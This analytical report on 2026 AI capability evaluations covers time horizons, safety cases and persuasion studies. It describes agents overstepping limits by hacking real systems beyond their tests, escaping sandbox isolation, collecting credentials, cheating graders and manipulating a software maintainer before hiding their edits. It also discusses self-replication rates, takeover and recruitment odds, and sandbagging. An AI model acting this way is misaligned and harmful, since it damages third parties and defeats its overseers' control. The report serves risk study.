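METR's November update included tasks that no program could mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then judged. A good design requires choosing a question worth asking and foreseeing how a model could score well without the ability being tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

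The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR, just as many competent proposals from people turn out not to be useful. The judgements also come from the staff of one organisation. Even so, both findings suggest that models are clearly worse at designing evaluations than at programming, but are improving.

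The weakness probably comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning requires a way to grade the model's attempts. One machine running a one-minute test can grade 1,440 attempts a day, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take six months, and people may still disagree about the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify and companies have deliberately sought improvement. It cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

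Progress on checkable tasks seems to carry over somewhat to tasks that are hard to verify. Models got better at designing evaluations in a year when their training relied heavily on automatic checks, which would otherwise be hard to explain. The main disagreement is over how much carries over, and it won't be settled soon. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

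METR's assessment of one of Anthropic's strongest models has the same shape. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. (Anthropic had the opportunity to edit the text before METR signed off on it.)

A takeover would involve many decisions with slow feedback. An AI waiting for the right moment to act gets no practice at choosing it, and would learn whether it chose well only after the attempt had succeeded or failed. People with quite ordinary judgement have seized countries, so an AI wouldn't need brilliant judgement. But those people had usually spent years among the people they meant to deceive or overthrow, and they knew whom to fear. An AI could learn some of this by reading. Judging by METR's results,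 though, reading a great deal has not yet made models reliable judges even of philosophical arguments, which consist entirely of text.

### Benchmarks and real work

On 18 November, two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures on how well its agents do work given to them by its own researchers. In a post about the "jagged frontier", or the unevenness of what AI can do, the company estimated that its agents could complete without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The October figures varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

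The 46% is far below what METR's results imply. An agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete a three-hour task about 87% of the time by METR's curve, or 93% by Ord's original formula. OpenAI's figures suggest a 50% horizon of slightly under three hours, around a tenth of METR's.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, and so leave out the messier tasks in real work.

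Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These divide an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models available in September by the companies' internal horizons, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. But 26.7 hours looks much too long for an 80% horizon, since METR measured a 50% horizon of about that length. The three formulas in the table put the 80% horizon at 4 to 9 hours. That is roughly 20 to 45 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the ratio of 33 seems about right and 133 seems too high.

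Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. OpenAI's researchers presumably measure a task by the time they or their colleagues would need, and their figure of slightly under three hours is well within that range. The comparison rests on a small set of tasks from 2025, but it could account for the whole difference at 50%.

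It can't account for the difference at 80%, which is much larger. On real work, the agents' success rate is already low for short tasks and falls slowly as tasks get longer. One would expect this if many failures have little to do with length, for instance because the instructions were unclear or the agent lacked access to something. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam answers in an addendum. METR made sure a person had completed every task in its original suite, whereas nobody at a company knows in advance which ideas will work.

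METR has known about the problem of realism from the start. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign that progress on the messy ones had levelled off.

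Naam disagrees about the pace, and says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The rise from 23% to 46% is inconclusive because the growth it implies depends on the curve. By Ord's original formula, the horizon on real work grew 1.9-fold from March to October, doubling about every seven and a half months. By METR's curve, it grew 3.4-fold, doubling about every four months, nearly as fast as on the benchmark. Researchers also tend to hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Anthropic has published much less about its agents' success on internal work, and its models may be further ahead.

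Naam is right that the 27-hour figure does not describe what an agent can do in an office. More realistically, an agent finishes about half of the half-day jobs that an expert colleague gives it, and does much better at some kinds of job than at others. At OpenAI, a researcher can look at the failed half and throw it away. But an agent working against people's wishes would have to recognise its own failures, in the kinds of work where models are worst at telling good from bad.

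## What AI agents can do through computers and through people

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI spent eleven days breaking into computers they had no permission to use before the company realised what was happening. The episode is some of the best evidence about what an AI without a body can do through computers. Such an AI would also need human helpers, and the evidence on whether it could persuade people to help comes mostly from persuasion experiments.

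### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which agents have to break into software and retrieve hidden answers. The company wanted to see what the models could do at their best, so it used fewer safeguards than in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got round both restrictions by leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, where they searched other companies' computers for help with the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models.

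At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and passwords for the company's messaging platform. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator rights over a group of research computers. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. It found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

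This took considerable ability. The agents used some security holes that nobody had reported, so they can't simply have read about them. They regained internet access and set up a new message board on the same day that OpenAI finished rebuilding the server they had been communicating through. Agents also work best with quick, clear feedback, which breaking into a computer provides.

The incident also bears on the shakiest assumption in Karnofsky's scenario, that AI systems would cooperate. The agents divided up the work, and when one asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, they did. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, reports that METR found some agents ran experiments that risked their own test scores because the results might help the group. A hard task and a place to leave notes seem to have been enough to start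 this cooperation.

But the cooperation was patchy, and some agents ignored requests to stop getting in the others' way. Most were also copies of the same model working on the same kind of problem. Karnofsky's scenario needs AIs with different jobs and owners to join in, including the ones people rely on for defence. But at Hugging Face, AI agents apparently helped the security team detect and stop the intrusion on the company's systems, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports.

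The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. They were very good at getting into computers but poor at judging whether it was worth doing. The attack on Hugging Face didn't help them pass, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they found their answers.

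Although none of this suggests a plan to seize power, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Carlsmith's argument predicts this kind of behaviour, because power is useful for almost any goal, even a trivial one. Some agents also wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued with it.

Ball is right that people could have switched the agents off, since OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of its security alert, but someone had to notice the problem first. One team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, yet the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how extensive this had become. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one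 people get.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model to break into a fictional target and said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

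| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
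| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated companies | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon the task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |

In each run, one agent worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours of active time. The companies had not prepared their systems for a test, so these incidents are better evidence of real hacking ability than benchmark scores are. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a later search of 481 million found no others as serious. These figures don't give a success rate, because nobody has said how many of those runs involved an attempt to hack an outside system.

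Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly concludes that both companies' models stayed focused on their assigned tests.

A belief that they were playing a game does not fully explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic gave roughly that explanation in July but withdrew it after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model stopped on its own, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A system with these faults can do damage without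 seeking power, though it would be bad at conspiring.

### Amodei's warning about a botnet

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled by a single operator. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

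AI systems are quickly getting better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute, a government body that tests AI models, had put the doubling time at eight months. Two models it tested after February did substantially better than either trend predicted.

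*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes several security experts who were sceptical. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls taking over the whole internet nearly impossible, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. This is a good argument against a complete takeover, but it is less reassuring about the damage agents could do, because different networks often rely on the same software. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, says agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

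Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says a swarm of AI agents has "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet is cheap to run because each hijacked device does something simple, whereas a swarm of agents needs models and a lot of computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can monitor them and cut them off. If they use a model that anyone can download, no provider can do this, but somebody has to pay for the computing.

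A provider can restrain a swarm that depends on its computing, but only if it is watching. In July the provider was OpenAI, which was paying for the swarm's computing and took eleven days to find out what the swarm was doing. A swarm might also need less computing than Lee assumes, since a few agents could direct many simple hijacked devices, as human criminals do now. This would put the AI at a disadvantage, however, because defenders would have far fewer agents to find and shut down.

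Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the idea "far-fetched" and complains that nobody has shown how it would get from concept to reality. Amodei did give few specifics, and the agents he was extrapolating from had run with their safeguards off. A takeover of the whole internet in 2027 seems unlikely, but very expensive damage is easier to believe. Even $900 billion in damage would be less than 1% of the world's annual output. In Stix and colleagues' terms, this would be a bounded loss of control, as long as people could eventually clean or replace the machines.

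### What an agent needs to outlast its developer

An agent normally keeps running because its developer or a customer pays for the computers. To keep running without their support, it would need a copy of its weights (the files that hold the model's adjustable numbers) and a computer powerful enough to run them. It would also need money or stolen access to keep using that computer, and a way to replace copies that people delete.

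The UK AI Security Institute measures these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests it published in 2025. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there.

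An agent would have to do all of this in sequence. If it had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time ($0.6^4$). The tests are also simpler than the real tasks and don't require the agent to stay undetected for long. The institute considered the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had not seen any of them try to copy themselves unprompted.

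In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a test of the later stages. Its researchers gave agents access to an isolated network containing computers with security holes. An agent succeeded if it broke into one, copied a model onto it and started a working replica that could repeat the process. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

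The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, instead of copying themselves, because they can't reach their own weights, according to The Decoder. Qwen models did copy themselves, but they succeeded in at most a third of attempts. To do the same, a strong model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer, and OpenAI has tightened access to its weights since the July attack.

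Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of equally vulnerable computers. In it, Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at that rate would bring the total to 169 million, almost certainly far more than the number of poorly protected computers that could run such a model.

Whether copies would spread outside a laboratory depends on something like the reproduction number of a disease. If each copy attacks $m$ computers before somebody removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of new copies it makes is

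$$R = m\,p.$$

The copies multiply if $R$, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. At the 81% success rate in Palisade's test, two attacks per copy would be enough for them to multiply. If only one attack in a hundred worked on well-maintained computers, each copy would need to make more than a hundred attacks before anyone stopped it, and every failed attack could expose it. Nobody has published good estimates of the success rate or the number of attacks per copy on real networks. The experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use agents to automate familiar kinds of attack.

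Hardware is another limit. The smaller Qwen model in Palisade's test has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. It ran on a single data-centre chip. Most home computers don't have that much memory, let alone the cameras and routers in an ordinary botnet. The strongest models need several such chips, and the owners of those chips usually monitor how people use them.

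Renting computing power would be simpler for an agent than stealing it. At a rough guess of $2 an hour for one chip, running a small model for a year would cost about $17,500. A person with a modest online business could afford that, but it is less clear that an agent could earn it. During its unauthorised access, Mythos 5 tried to use payment accounts and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. It failed, and got what it needed from a free service instead.

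### Persuasion in conversation

AI systems are now better at changing people's minds in typed conversation than people who do it for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 conversations with about 6,900 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with either an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had also chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

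| Human persuaders | Points of agreement gained, compared with a neutral chat | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching didn't help debaters much, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no good evidence that any of the 275 human persuaders was better than the AI.

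The AI won largely because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI posing as a person in a chat would have to write at human length and speed too, so it would lose its main advantage. It would still be as persuasive as a world-class debater, and it could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

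AI can also get people to act. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the size of an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, so an AI that is very good at changing opinions may be no better than others at getting people to do things.

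*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models were more persuasive and that training a model specifically to persuade had an even larger effect. The same methods tended to make models less accurate, so part of their advantage may come from false claims.

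### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in all these experiments agreed to the conversation and were paid for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

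The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero, and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert assistant had few chances to discuss basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. This only partly explains why it had less effect than the open conversation. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was twice as large, but still only about a fifth of the open conversation's. The brevity of the covert remarks probably explains the rest.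 When the assistant raised basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Users of the covert assistant were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A more forceful assistant would presumably have changed more minds and aroused more suspicion.

These results are reassuring about attempts by a company or an AI to shift a whole population's opinions by dropping hints, but less so about an AI that wants help from a few particular people, since it could choose whom to approach and start the conversation itself. Velez and colleagues also deliberately kept the assistant restrained and did not train it to persuade, so a determined attempt might work better. But they chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, whereas most people have much firmer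 opinions about committing crimes for a stranger.

### From a changed mind to a loyal helper

One conversation can be enough to change someone's answer to a policy question, but the person gives up nothing by changing it. Someone helping with a takeover might have to keep a secret for months, lie to colleagues and risk prison. Nobody has run an experiment on whether people can be persuaded to do that, and getting them to sign a petition or make a small donation is very weak evidence that they can. Helpers would also talk to other people, who could talk them out of it.

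The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the closest thing to a real test, which happened by accident during a cyber test in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions that nobody had asked for against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

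The maintainer refused. The institute says it had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way, and it can't be sure whether the agent believed they were real. The agent came up with the idea of manipulating somebody and kept trying, but it failed against a person whose work includes being suspicious of strangers' code. This is only one case, and the institute says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the actions.

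Secrecy makes recruitment much harder than persuasion. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time, and each has a probability $h$ of agreeing to help and a probability $r$ of reporting it, while everyone else ignores it. The chance that it recruits $n$ helpers before anyone reports it is

$$\left(\frac{h}{h+r}\right)^{n}.$$

If people are as likely to report an AI as to help it, its chance of recruiting five helpers before anyone reports it is about 3%. If they are ten times as likely to help as to report it, the chance is 62% for five helpers and 15% for twenty. The persuasion experiments provide almost no evidence about how likely people are to do either. An AI could improve its odds by choosing people carefully or by hiding the purpose of the work.

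### Running a business and hiring people

Hiding the purpose of a task is the more plausible method, since someone paid to deliver a parcel doesn't need to be loyal to the sender. The best-known example of an AI hiring someone, the GPT-4 story that Harari tells, is weak evidence. In that 2023 test, a researcher suggested the website for hiring workers and operated the browser for the model. GPT-4 came up with a lie when the worker asked whether it was a robot, but it didn't find and manage a worker alone.

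Evidence about running a business is also thin, and much of it is old. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set prices, and Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves when it asked. It lost money because it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Newer models ran the shop better later that year, though customers could still persuade them to make foolish deals.

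The models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably run such a shop competently, though perhaps not honestly. In a business test that Anthropic mentions in its assessment, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to engage in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. Ordering goods and paying people to move them is mostly office work, which suits agents better than recruiting conspirators does. But a business leaves invoices, tax records and annoyed customers, and an AI trying to stay hidden would have to manage all of these for years.

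An AI agent might not have to earn the money it spends. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report finds that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes work such as transferring assets. An agent that manages a company's accounts can pay suppliers and contractors as part of its job, and the people it pays have little reason to ask who approved the payment.

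## What evaluators conclude about today's systems

Several organisations that have weighed evidence like this broadly agree, as of late 2026, that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. Much of their case is that the systems aren't yet capable enough, which researchers call an inability argument.

### The inability argument

A system that can't do what a catastrophe requires will not cause one, whatever it wants. AI developers were relying mainly on arguments of this kind when *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) came out. Scheming means that an AI hides its real goals and works towards them covertly. The chance of disaster from scheming is

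$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{AI schemes})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{AI schemes}).$$

Nobody has a good way to measure how likely an AI is to scheme. Evaluators can instead make an inability argument, which means showing that a scheming AI would almost certainly fail. If it would succeed one time in a thousand, the risk is at most 0.1%, even if the AI is certain to scheme. With a success rate of one in five, people would be relying mostly on the AI's good intentions.

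Evaluators can also argue that a model is unable to scheme, by showing that it can't reason well enough about its own situation to hide anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind took this approach in 2025, with eleven tests of whether a model can reason about itself and its surroundings and five of whether it can get around oversight. They found no concerning level of either ability in the models of the time.

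*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) counts an AI system as unable to cause a catastrophe only if it couldn't cause one in any setting it could realistically be in, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A model doesn't meet this standard if it is harmless only because nobody has given it a password, which a capable agent might get anyway, or only because it refuses to do harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists training a model to refuse as support for the claim that it is incapable. This seems a mistake, because a model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and further training can remove the refusal.

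The argument has four steps:

1. Threat model. Assessors list the ways in which the system could cause a catastrophe.
2. Proxy tasks. They design tests that a system would have to pass if it could carry out any of those plans.
3. Elicitation. They try to get the best performance the system can give, and it still fails.
4. Safety margin. They check that it fails by enough for the conclusion to hold while people go on improving it and finding new uses for it.

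*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through a similar sequence for hacking, from the kinds of attack people fear to the tests that would rule them out.

### Where the argument can break

Clymer and colleagues admit that the list of threats is hard to defend, because testers are unlikely to think of every strategy. OpenAI had intended the agents in its July test to work alone, but hundreds of them cooperated. An assessment of what one agent could do by itself would have missed this.

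A proxy task is useful only if failing it means failing at the real thing. An agent that can't install itself on a new computer might pay a person to do it. A few failures also prove little. If a model fails all of $n$ independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that fails a task 50 times in a row might still succeed at it almost 6% of the time. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Even 0.1% might be too high for a task that thousands of copies of the model can attempt unnoticed.

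Testers often fail to draw out a system's full ability because they lack time, money or good tools. In First Proof, the organisers' own trials with publicly available models produced far fewer proofs than OpenAI and Google DeepMind got from their systems. Better models explain some of the gap, but anyone who had relied on the organisers' trials would have greatly underestimated what AI could do.

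A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to fine-tune the model on the proxy tasks, for instance on recordings of people doing them, and to accept only failures that persist afterwards. This training should make holding back harder, because it keeps pushing the network towards success. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a different check on GPT-5, in which an AI reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating but helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. Such a review is reliable only to the extent that what a model writes matches what it is doing. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead.

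Since the summer, testing the full extent of an agent's abilities has also come into conflict with testing it safely. The UK AI Security Institute used to give agents internet access because real attackers would have it. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident, in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). On 1 October, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access. The controls are sensible, but an agent tested with fewer tools may score lower than it would with the tools an attacker could give it.

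The safety margin shrinks as models improve. If an ability doubles every $T$ months, a margin of a factor $M$ lasts

$$t=T\log_2 M.$$

METR's latest doubling time for time horizons is 3.6 months. At that rate, a tenfold margin lasts a year and a twofold margin lasts less than four months. Some of the reviews below took about that long to appear.

### The verdicts of 2026

The broadest assessment is the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, survey published research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026) summarises its main finding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's own models, and METR wrote two reviews of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of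 the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, which means that a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers AI that does AI research.

| Assessment | Published | Evidence and access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | February | Published research | Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas |
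| METR on agents inside four companies | May | A pilot exercise in which the companies took part | Agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but not make it highly robust |
| Anthropic | 14 August, on models up to 15 July | The company's own data | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, up from very low in February |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of its report, and nothing else | Risk is probably low, mainly because capabilities are limited |
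| METR on automated research | 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Catastrophic risk was low, but the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for situations that people have no clear way to reverse, so the summer's incidents don't contradict it. It is out of date in other ways, because when it came out, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours and no one outside Anthropic had tested a Mythos model.

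METR's finding about rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or control, has held up well. Two months after METR published it, OpenAI's agents did roughly what it described, and they couldn't continue once the company began stopping the test runs. METR's finding is also the closest thing in the table to an outside assessment of OpenAI's and Google's systems. The UK AI Security Institute doubted that 2025 models could copy themselves, which is consistent with METR's finding.

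When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called the risk from misalignment very low. It later raised the rating to "low", explaining that its models' behavior in the cybersecurity test incidents had made it more uncertain. The first of the eight main claims in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", or roughly the skill to do harm without detection. Most of the others concern the models' inclinations or the safeguards around them, and Anthropic holds them with varying confidence. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, however, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent catastrophic harm.

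Jurkovic and colleagues reached the same rating for a different reason. They based it mostly on the models' limited capability and only a little on safeguards or alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This makes their agreement less reassuring. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the rating will no longer hold once the models become capable enough, even if nothing else about them changes.

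### When the tests run out

A test puts an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails it. METR had this problem with Anthropic's Mythos models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is too wide to show whether the model can manage a day's work or a week's.

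In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR said these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

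That conclusion depended on the general trend, the model's visible lapses of judgement and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It was reasonable, and Anthropic says METR's testing of a later model, Mythos 5.1, also fitted the trend. But an expert's judgement from a trend is weaker evidence than a test the model has failed, because it could miss a model that has jumped ahead of the trend. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its report.

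Evaluators have also looked for other kinds of evidence. METR's June 2026 progress report mentions eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also treats "noteworthy absences of evidence" as informative. For example, if agents could build profitable companies unaided, somebody would probably have noticed by now. This reasoning is sensible for abilities that people have good reason to use and advertise, but it works less well for those that appeared only recently or that an AI would have reason to hide.

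Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its researchers after Claude Opus 4.6 reached the limit of what the company's tests for automated research could measure. The researchers said the model could not fully replace an entry-level colleague who worked remotely. Their knowledge of the work gives their answers an advantage over benchmark results. But the sample was small and drawn entirely from Anthropic's staff, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk.

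By August 2026, models scored so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests could no longer separate them. The company kept its rating for automated research at low, though with noticeably less conviction, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Harder tests would help, but they are slow and expensive to make. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, or nearly $1 million at $300 an hour. The new tests would lose some of their value within months if the next models passed them.

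### Models that recognise tests

The International AI Safety Report observed in February that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. METR (2026) raised the same worry in March in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI argues that people are losing the ability to observe how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. The researcher expects future experiments to reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human constraints.

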